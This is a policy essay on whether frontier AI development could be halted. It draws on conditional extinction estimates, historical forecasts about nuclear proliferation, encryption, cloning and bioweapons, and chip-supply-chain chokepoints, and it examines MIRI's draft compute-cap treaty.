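He proposed that people measure their efforts by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and doubling the odds earns one point of dignity. One point raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, but a 0.1% chance only to 0.2%. (These percentages are illustrations, since he gave no exact figure.) Both gains count equally, so people who think the situation is almost hopeless still have something to work for.

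By the definition above, the post comes very close to claiming that doom is locked in, because Yudkowsky could see no action that would bring the risk noticeably below 1. He thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. This is an argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but not against a treaty.

Even so, the post did not tell people to give up. Yudkowsky asked himself whether dying with dignity meant accepting certain death and replied, "Don't be ridiculous". Other writers disagreed with his framing or his odds. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed, but criticizes the slogan as demotivating. It proposes looking instead for "outs", the card-game term for cards that would still save a losing hand. *Success without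 dignity* disputes the odds on the grounds that one can imagine humanity surviving without much care or competence, but grants that this may be wishful thinking.

*MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reports that MIRI had become even more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy change its new top priority. In terms of the formula, MIRI had lost hope of lowering P(doom if not stopped) and turned to raising P(stop). Its leaders were no less pessimistic about alignment by the time of the 2025 book, but they now had an action to recommend.

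### How headlines turn estimates into fatalism

Irving gave a 50% chance of death, but said in the same sentence that our actions will determine the outcome. The headline of Milmo's *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (2026) quotes only "50% chance we all die". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) likewise quotes Christiano's "Most people could die" without either of the conditions he attached.

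Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* made a subtler change. Hubinger had said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The article paraphrased this as saying that the company lacks the tools to stop AI from wiping out humankind. The paraphrase leaves out that people who do not know how to make a machine safe can still decide not to build it.

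Conditional estimates are misread mostly because they get shortened. Such an estimate needs at least three numbers and an explanation of what "stop" means, but a headline has room for only one number. That number then reads like a weather forecast, a prediction of something people can't change. The problem is worst for high estimates, because a reader who sees only 87.5% will naturally mistake Anna for Clara.

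Not every reader of these figures becomes a fatalist. Axios found that people outside the laboratories were increasingly hearing them as a safety alarm. It compared them to Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Most people would demand that Boeing not build the aircraft. David Krueger, who runs the AI-risk non-profit Evitable, responded similarly to the risk from AI, telling the L.A. Times that "we need to stop AI now". The Dutch piece in Joop restates Hinton's figure as an 80–90% chance of survival and discusses how to raise it, starting with cooperation between the United States and China.

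### Amodei's objection to the dice

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of "grim cosmic dice". It matters how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it is willing, or obliged, to hold the model back when something looks wrong. He says the right choices can make the risks very small.

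Amodei is right that a single fixed number misdescribes the problem. But the dice metaphor assumes both that the odds are fixed and that somebody has to roll, and he rejects only the first assumption. Because he considers a pause infeasible, he accepts that the dice will be rolled and hopes to improve humanity's odds. In the formula, he sets P(stop) close to zero and tries to lower P(doom if not stopped).

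Irving uses the same image to argue for the opposite policy. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says he would rather have time to work out the safety of AI than go on "massively rolling the dice". Both men believe that choices change the risk, but they disagree about how much care can reduce it without a pause. A pause would gain little if Amodei is right that care can make the risk very small, but it looks much better if care can only bring the risk down from 50% to 30%.

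### When a small chance of stopping counts as none

A critic could object that the distinction between Anna and Clara hardly matters if the chance of a stop is tiny. If Anna's P(stop) is one in a thousand, her P(doom) is 0.949, which is practically 0.95, and the critic could ask why that shouldn't count as locked in.

Anyone who calls the chance of a stop negligible has to say how small a chance is too small to matter. Suppose a campaign could raise that chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. By Anna's figures, this would cut the risk of extinction by 0.00075. Among eight billion people, that is six million lives saved in expectation, and few governments would call a programme that saved that many people negligible.

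Expected value is a poor guide when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous, since almost any scheme can then seem justified, whatever it requires. Yudkowsky himself warns in his post against desperate schemes whose only defence is that everyone will die otherwise. So it's reasonable to dismiss attempts whose chance of success falls below some cut-off. But a sensible cut-off depends on the resources an attempt needs, the harm it might do, and what else the same effort could achieve. Someone who thinks that alignment research offers better odds than a treaty has a good reason to do that research, but they haven't shown that catastrophe is locked in, because on their own view the research might prevent it.

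A cut-off also requires more precision than anyone in this debate claims. Applying a 1% cut-off requires telling a 0.5% chance of a stop from a 2% chance. Irving says even his 50% estimate is not precise, and Hinton calls such numbers gut feeling.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that when philosophers dismiss AI risk, it is often unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. People who dismiss the chance of stopping AI development should likewise explain whether they think a stop won't happen or think a small chance of one isn't worth pursuing. Evidence can count against the first claim because it is a forecast. The second is a judgement about how to act, and the people who would bear the risk have as much right to make it as the companies that create the risk.

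For a few people, P(stop) depends partly on their own choices. Irving thinks that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the laboratories and the leaders of a couple of countries, could slow AI down if they agreed to. He adds that none of the company heads wants to hear this. An ordinary voter can reasonably take their reluctance as given when estimating P(stop), but a chief executive who puts it at one in a thousand, and therefore does not try to bring about a stop, is partly predicting his own behaviour.

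## The historical record: forecasts that a dangerous technology could not be stopped

People who put the chance of stopping AI close to zero often argue from history that people have always built whatever they could. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey, later defence secretary, said that "so far no country has resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it had the ability. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) quotes him in a survey of six decades of nuclear forecasts, most of which proved far too pessimistic. By one estimate of the time, Canada could have built a bomb from 1957, but it never did.

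### The nuclear states that never appeared

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told a news conference that he was "haunted" by the fear that the number of nuclear powers, then four, might reach ten by 1970 and between fifteen and twenty by 1975. According to *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012), he then spoke of a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the bomb. Kennedy meant the total number of nuclear states, although Yusuf paraphrases him as predicting that many *new* ones. By the end of 1975 six countries had exploded a nuclear device: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India. Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, was probably a seventh nuclear power. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine.

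Kennedy's forecast left open the possibility that the spread could be stopped. His sentence included the words "unless we are successful", which Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* preserves and Gard replaces with an ellipsis. He wanted a test ban, and he got a partial one that August. Five years later the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. His forecast failed partly because governments shared his fear and acted on it, so it is a poor example of a mistaken warning.

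Other forecasters named countries, which makes their lists easier to check. The table compares four lists that Yusuf reports with what happened later. It counts Israel, and also South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them.

| Forecaster | States named | Deadline | Had the bomb by then | Ever built it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 | 1965 | 2 | 3 |
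| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | 8 | 1973 | 2 | 4 |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | 8 | 1985 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 | None | n/a | 2 |

Together the lists include 24 states, counting East and West Germany separately, and six of them built a bomb. The 1960 study measured only technical and industrial ability, so it did not predict that all twelve of its countries would go ahead. That makes it a good test of Healey's claim, and nine of the twelve never built a weapon.

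Yusuf thinks early analysts went wrong mainly by treating technology as the driving force and neglecting intent. China was poor but determined to get nuclear weapons, while the richer Sweden, Canada and West Germany decided they could do without them. American intelligence officers were less pessimistic than independent experts, and in 1960 they judged that European allies would hold back as long as they could trust American security guarantees. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* adds treaties and tough penalties such as sanctions to the list of restraints, and warns that the good record may not last. Practical obstacles mattered too. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what a country needs besides the will: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, many kinds of specialist, money, and institutions that can manage a huge construction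 project.

Beaton's record shows how a single event can sway a forecaster. In 1962 he and John Maddox argued that the right incentives could keep capable countries from building the bomb. China tested one in 1964, and two years later Beaton warned of as many as 32 potential nuclear states by 1995. The actual number that year was eight, so his 1962 view was much more accurate than his later warning.

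The 1975 CIA report described the most realistic policy as merely to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts", much as Noah Smith now thinks people might slow AI but can't halt it. Yet eight of the ten countries on the CIA's list never built a weapon, and several gave up under American pressure. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts shared a picture of steady nuclear spread, which led them to think of policy changes mostly as faster or stronger versions of existing policy.

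Forecasters overestimated how many countries would build the bomb, but they underestimated how quickly the most determined ones could. In August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, American analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. They also expected China's first device to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. The nuclear restraint of Sweden or Canada is therefore weak evidence about what the United States or China will do with AI.

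Fear of a rival distorted the estimates too. In 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles deployed by mid-1961, but it had four. Yusuf finds that such exaggeration helped the arms control movement but also gave the American security establishment a reason to build far more weapons than deterrence required. Because well-funded agencies have misjudged competitors so badly before, claims that a competitor will never slow down warrant caution.

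### Snow's certainty

The novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow went further than Kennedy. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960, he said it was certain that unless the powers agreed to restrict nuclear weapons, more countries would acquire them and some of the bombs would go off within ten years.

In the ten years after Snow's forecast, nobody exploded a nuclear weapon except in a test. Part of the condition he attached to the forecast was also not met, since the nuclear powers agreed a partial test ban and the bomb spread more slowly than he expected. But some luck was involved. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and in both accidents conventional explosives inside the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

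A decade without an explosion shows that one wasn't certain, but the danger could still have been serious. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without an explosion would have been 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of getting through the 66 years since Snow spoke would have been only about 3%, so the longer record is much better evidence that his fear was exaggerated.

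### Secrets that got out

Some pessimists were right. In June 1945 seven scientists working on the atomic project in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, told the American government that it couldn't prevent an arms race by keeping the science secret or buying up the world's uranium. They thought Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps within a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Many of their colleagues had agreed with them. The Spectator recalled in 1954 that scientists had expected both halves of the world to own large numbers of bombs within fifteen years, perhaps less.

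Spies helped the Soviet Union develop the bomb. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs met a Soviet courier in Santa Fe in June 1945 and gave him a detailed description of the bomb, including a diagram. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a commentary on a history of the hydrogen bomb, a Soviet physicist who joined the atomic espionage office after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them classified American ones.

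Franck's group predicted that secrecy would fail and asked for an international agreement instead, but they did not conclude that the race was unstoppable. They were right about secrecy, but nobody seriously tried their proposal before the race began.

Strong encryption is the better example of a technology that a government tried to contain and couldn't. US export law treated encryption software as a weapon. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon circulated abroad. Two years later Eric Hughes wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* that "cryptography will ineluctably spread over the whole globe". He gave no date, but his forecast soon proved right. The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials unlock encrypted calls, but hardly anyone wanted it. In January 2000 the government dropped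 most of its export controls.

By then the mathematics was public, and banks and online shops needed the software. Anyone could copy it at almost no cost, and officials could not get the copies back.

### Airliners, reactors and clones

People also made confident forecasts about civilian technologies. In the 1960s, many expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades. The makers of Concorde hoped to sell about 350, and American officials foresaw a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Britain and France built twenty Concordes, fourteen of which entered airline service, and Congress stopped funding the American rival in 1971.

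High fuel costs did much to hold back civil supersonic flight. Sonic booms were the other cause, because they led the United States to ban such flights over land in 1973. In 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban. By then it had lasted half a century, a long pause compared with the AI debate, where people argue over whether a delay of one or two years is possible.

MacKenzie discusses the failed airliner prophecy alongside Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip. He argues that Moore's Law was partly self-fulfilling because engineers and investors expected the doubling and planned for it. A similar expectation about supersonic airliners failed because of physics and fuel costs. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI.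 It quotes two historians who hold that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". If investors fund AGI because they consider it inevitable, their belief makes it more likely, though it can't guarantee that the engineering will work.

Nuclear power shows that a technology can be held back even when its product is widely needed. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about a thousand American reactors by 2000, but there were 104. Rising construction costs, slower growth in demand and public opposition after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 kept the industry far below its forecast.

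Many commentators also assumed that someone would clone a human being, whatever the law said. After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, the physicist Richard Seed said that he would clone a person, and in January 2001 the fertility doctors Panayiotis Zavos and Severino Antinori announced a plan to do so within about two years. In December 2002 the company Clonaid claimed the birth of a cloned girl but never produced proof. A quarter of a century after the 2001 announcement, nobody has publicly shown a cloned human being.

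Many countries banned human reproductive cloning, but other factors also discouraged it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and similar attempts in women would have caused miscarriages and birth defects. Most infertile couples had better options. The combination of strong revulsion and weak demand was probably enough to prevent human cloning, and neither clearly applies to AI.

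### Bans that somebody broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

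The convention had no inspectors, so a superpower could cheat on it for almost two decades. This is a more worrying precedent for an AI treaty than the nuclear one, because it shows what can happen when rivals sign an agreement they can't verify. Still, most countries did stay out of germ warfare, though not only because of the treaty. The weapons were unpredictable on a battlefield, and the countries most able to make them already had nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

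Only an informal norm restrained heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to proceed before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, breaking the norm with modest resources. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made such editing a specific criminal offence.

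Over the next six years no other team publicly confirmed such a birth, although in 2025 several American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos. The case suggests that a norm can survive a violation even if it can't prevent every one. For superintelligence, the failure to prevent every violation matters more than the norm's survival if a single violation could be fatal, as MIRI believes.

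### Can people uninvent a weapon?

The saying that you can't uninvent the bomb assumes that knowledge, once gained, stays available. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi challenged this assumption in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) by distinguishing explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which exists in the people who have it. For example, a cyclist can ride without being able to explain how, and a beginner can't learn to ride from a list of instructions.

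The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi draw their evidence from the history of the bomb and from interviews with its designers. In a newspaper summary of their argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the weapon would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Soviet designers had Fuchs's description, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, yet they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that having to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war explains much of the delay. But Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project.

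By the 1990s American nuclear weapons designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but they insisted that these couldn't replace human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was falling. If all of them retired without training successors, a later generation would have to go through something like the original process of invention, and in that qualified sense the bomb would have been uninvented.

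Later work gives the argument some support. Gusterson (2005), writing after the United States had stopped nuclear testing, describes weapons scientists so cautious that a new epoxy in an ageing warhead could alarm a design team. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also involves its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons.

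In the 1960s, however, the Livermore laboratory in California asked young physicists to design a bomb from unclassified sources, in what it called the Nth Country Experiment. They were chosen for their ignorance of weapons, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, and they came up with a credible design. They didn't have to make plutonium or build anything, so the experiment left most of the practical skills untested, but it does suggest that the basic design is easier to work out again than the sociologists' argument might imply. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device fairly quickly.

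Tacit knowledge matters in AI as well. Meta reportedly offered individual researchers more than $100 million in 2025, which would make little sense if everything they knew were in published papers. After a long halt, a new team would probably need time to relearn how to manage a very large training run. But much of the skill is already in code, which people can store and copy exactly, and if an AI system could do AI research, much of the remaining skill would be in a file too. The loss of tacit knowledge might therefore have helped an early halt more than it would help a late one.

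### How well the cases carry over to AI

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes many more technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many contemporaries thought them inevitable. The military examples include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Civilian examples include mechanised sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

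Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that were built and mostly forget those that were only planned. When they do notice an abandoned project, they are tempted to assume it could never have worked. *No True Scotland*, an essay on whether ancient societies count as evidence about modern technology, makes a related point about lost records. It cites wooden towers in second-century Peshawar, perhaps 400 to 700 feet tall, that burned down completely after lightning strikes. The essay recommends admitting a wide range of historical cases as evidence before deciding how much weight to give each.

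That is sensible advice for finding out what is possible, but it can't show how often restraint occurs, because a researcher who looks for abandoned technologies will find plenty of them. Maas listed about 160 candidates and said many still needed much more analysis. Some look doubtful as examples of restraint. He attributes the early decline of the electric car partly to drivers who saw petrol engines as more masculine, but weak batteries are a simpler explanation. The generals gave up little by doing without Teller's bomb, since nobody had a sensible use for it.

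The better cases are those where people gave up something they wanted. Maas finds a few in which the real reason seems to have been concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Even a few such cases are enough to disprove the claim that states *never* hold back from a useful weapon.

Many of his other cases are delays, which are evidence against only some of the claims about AI. One substantial, deliberate delay of a comparable race would be strong evidence against the unstoppable-race claim. No number of delays can refute the inevitability claim, because its defenders can always say that somebody will build AGI later. Historians can show that people have delayed a technology for fifty years, even though they can't show that it will never arrive. For most practical purposes, a delay that long is what supporters of a long pause want.

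AI is harder to restrain than most of these examples because it is more useful. Maas notes that unilateral restraint was easier when a project was long and uncertain and brought no rewards along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. The lack of rewards along the way helped to end many military projects, but it applies even less to AI now than it did in 2022, because companies have since sold each generation of models while training the next.

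Nuclear weapons show that high military value doesn't rule out restraint, but the countries that held back often had a substitute. West Germany and Japan could rely on American bombs without building their own. The equivalent for superintelligence is unclear. An ally might share the benefits of a safe system, but if nobody can control the system, relying on an ally to build it offers no protection.

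The nuclear record is the better guide to whether governments could prevent the next, more powerful model, because training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, requires scarce material, in this case specialised chips. The encryption record is more useful for judging whether they could withdraw models already in circulation. A finished model is a file that can be copied, and once somebody has published it, officials have no more chance of getting it back than they had with PGP.

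### What base rate the cases yield

Of the eight best-known cases here, four forecasts were wrong (Kennedy's, Snow's, and those about supersonic airliners and cloning), two were right (the atomic secret and encryption), and two had mixed results (germ weapons and genome editing). This 50% failure rate is not a reliable base rate for estimating the chance that the pessimists are wrong about AI, because writers chose these cases for being memorable, and no one has a complete list from which to draw a fair sample.

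The nuclear record comes closest to a base rate, because historians have counted the programmes. Maas puts the number that countries undertook or considered at roughly 31 to 38. Ten countries, including South Africa, built their own bomb, so between 68% and 74% of the programmes ended without one. In the nuclear record, then, a country that considered building the technology usually did not go on to build it.

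The inevitability claim is instead about whether *everybody* will hold back. By that measure, restraint clearly failed with the bomb, since the United States had built it before most of the world knew it was possible. Suppose five countries or companies could build AGI and each has a 70% chance of abstaining, independently of the others. The chance that all five abstain is 0.7⁵, or 17%. With ten, it falls to 3%. The nuclear figure, though it seems reassuring, is therefore discouraging for anyone who thinks a single builder is enough for catastrophe.

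That sum is weak because it treats countries as independent, when they watch one another. In 1977 the analysts Lewis Dunn and William Overholt drew up chains of nations in which each new bomb would provoke the next. One ran through Argentina, Brazil and Chile to Venezuela. Argentina and Brazil did fear each other's nuclear programmes, but the link between them encouraged restraint instead. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities, and neither has built a bomb.

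## The chip supply chain as physical evidence that frontier AI can be halted

Under an AI agreement, inspectors could monitor specialised chips much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium. A few factories make nearly all of the best chips, using machines sold by only one company, which is Dutch. A step that so few suppliers control is a chokepoint, because closing it stops every later step.

If governments can close these chokepoints, they can physically stop the race, whether or not they choose to. But the effect could range from slower growth in a few years to a halt within days, depending on which chokepoint they close. Their ability to stop the race also weakens as chips spread and algorithms improve.

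### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chip factories use light to print patterns on silicon discs, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines commercially. Reuters' *ASML mit Rekordumsatz und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026) puts its share of the whole lithography market, including older kinds of machine, at an estimated 94%. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is an average of about €240 million each.

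If ASML stopped deliveries tomorrow, chip factories would keep running on the machines they have, and the effect would come later. DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) estimates that ASML's plans imply a capacity of about 85 standard EUV machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so stopping deliveries for those two years would deprive the industry of nearly 200. Existing machines would also deteriorate if ASML's engineers stopped servicing them.

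The next link is fabrication. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9%. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) reports that TSMC's share was 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025, so production has become more concentrated in one company. These figures cover all contract chips, including cheap ones for cars and washing machines, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the most advanced chips.

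Closing TSMC would cut off most new AI chips within months. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but customers would have to adapt their designs to a different factory, and neither company has enough spare capacity to replace TSMC. Governments could instead forbid TSMC to make AI chips but let it keep making phone chips, which brought in 21% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

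AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies supply nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts their rounded second-quarter shares at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. The first two are South Korean and Micron is American, so two governments could stop most of the supply. Nobody could replace that supply quickly. Memory makers' revenue rose 369% in a year while they shipped only about 4% more memory, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026), and suppliers expect shortages into 2028 and beyond.

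American companies also design most AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon accounting for much of the rest. If Nvidia closed, its rivals would take over some of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC, but the US government could order all three companies to stop.

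Large data centres are the last link, and closing them would stop training at once. They are also the least concentrated link, because many companies own them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked was in the United States and about 15% was in China.

The most concentrated links in the supply chain are therefore the slowest to have an effect. A decision by one company in the Netherlands could restrict the supply of chips in 2028, but to stop a training run next week, officials would have to act at the data centre.

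### Why compute is easier to control than code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of why governments can control AI through its hardware. It compares compute with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a program without taking it from its owner, but a chip can be in only one place at a time.

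"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier or government can keep somebody from getting it. It is quantifiable, so officials can set a limit and check it. Finally, only a few companies make the chips.

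A worked example shows how the counting goes. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about what Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. A chip like Nvidia's H100 might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The company then needs

5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 160,000 chips.

An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they have been running can calculate the largest model the site could have trained.

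If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run needs about 220 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 190,000 American homes. A site using that much power is hard to hide. In 2025 an environmental law group used a hired aircraft and a thermal camera to photograph more than thirty gas turbines running at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. A government with satellites can monitor such sites better than campaigners can.

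Sastry and his co-authors also suggest enforcing limits through the chips. Manufacturers could restrict the connections between chips so that nobody could join too many together, or build in a control that required several parties to approve a large training run. Some of these ideas still needed basic research in 2024. They also warn that controls could threaten privacy, concentrate power and push other countries to build their own supply chains. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. That gets harder as small amounts of compute become more powerful.

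### MIRI's draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is an early draft treaty to stop dangerous AI development by limiting compute. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto the coalition's decisions.

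The treaty would require every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect hardly any private individuals. The treaty would also set limits on training. The last column of the table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would take to reach each limit, assuming the same useful speed per chip as before.

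| Training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 5 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 6 months |

The two kinds of limit support each other. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could break the rules, but would need years to train a large new model from scratch. The limits are weakest against further training of existing models, which such a cluster could do in six months.

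These limits are strict. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that treaty drafts generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's ceiling, poses systemic risk, but still allows developers to train it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid training another model like it, though people could keep using existing models.

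To enforce this, coalition governments would use sales records, intelligence, electricity monitoring, inspections and whistleblower tips to find existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips because the technology for checking them remotely is immature.

Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They want such a treaty, though, and no country has tested the inspections. They say chip controls alone would leave several ways around a halt, so their plan also needs a search for old chips, restrictions on research, and a willingness to disrupt projects outside the agreement.

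### Chips that companies already own

Closing ASML or TSMC would not affect the chips already in service. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so each year of delay leaves governments with more than three times as much hardware to find. By 2025 Colossus alone held about 200,000 chips, more than enough for the example run. Even with the supply chain shut, companies could probably keep training frontier models for years by diverting chips from their customers.

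This objection defeats any plan that covers only new chips, but it weakens a plan that covers data centres much less, because most existing chips are in large buildings owned by well-known companies. Officials would have more trouble with the smaller stocks. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so even a tiny fraction of the world's total could matter.

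Leaving monitored chips in place also allows what arms control specialists call breakout. A government could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. It would finish the example run in three months with 160,000 chips, or in about three weeks with 640,000. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI. They note that if governments dismantled the chips and factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

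### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

That middle figure is close to the 160,000 chips in the example. But those chips went to many buyers, and nobody can use them for a frontier run until they are together in a building with enough power. Smuggling was also easier because China's government did not support the American rules. A treaty that China had signed and wanted to enforce would make it harder. If China stayed outside the treaty, the record suggests that export controls would slow it down but not stop it.

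Chinese companies have also had the simpler option of using American chips in other countries. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department published a rule meant to stop companies headquartered in China from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Officials who want to control training therefore need to know who is using a chip as well as where it is.

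### China's own machines and chips

China could in time build a supply chain that foreign governments can't close. ASML has never sold it an EUV machine, because the Dutch government has refused permission, but China still accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. It bought older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used such machines to make fairly advanced processors for Huawei by printing a pattern in several passes, though at a higher cost and with more defects than TSMC. SMIC's share of the contract chipmaking market reached 5.4% in the second quarter, almost level with Samsung's, but it mostly makes older kinds of chip.

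Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Matching ASML, which delivers dozens of reliable machines each year, would take much more than a prototype.

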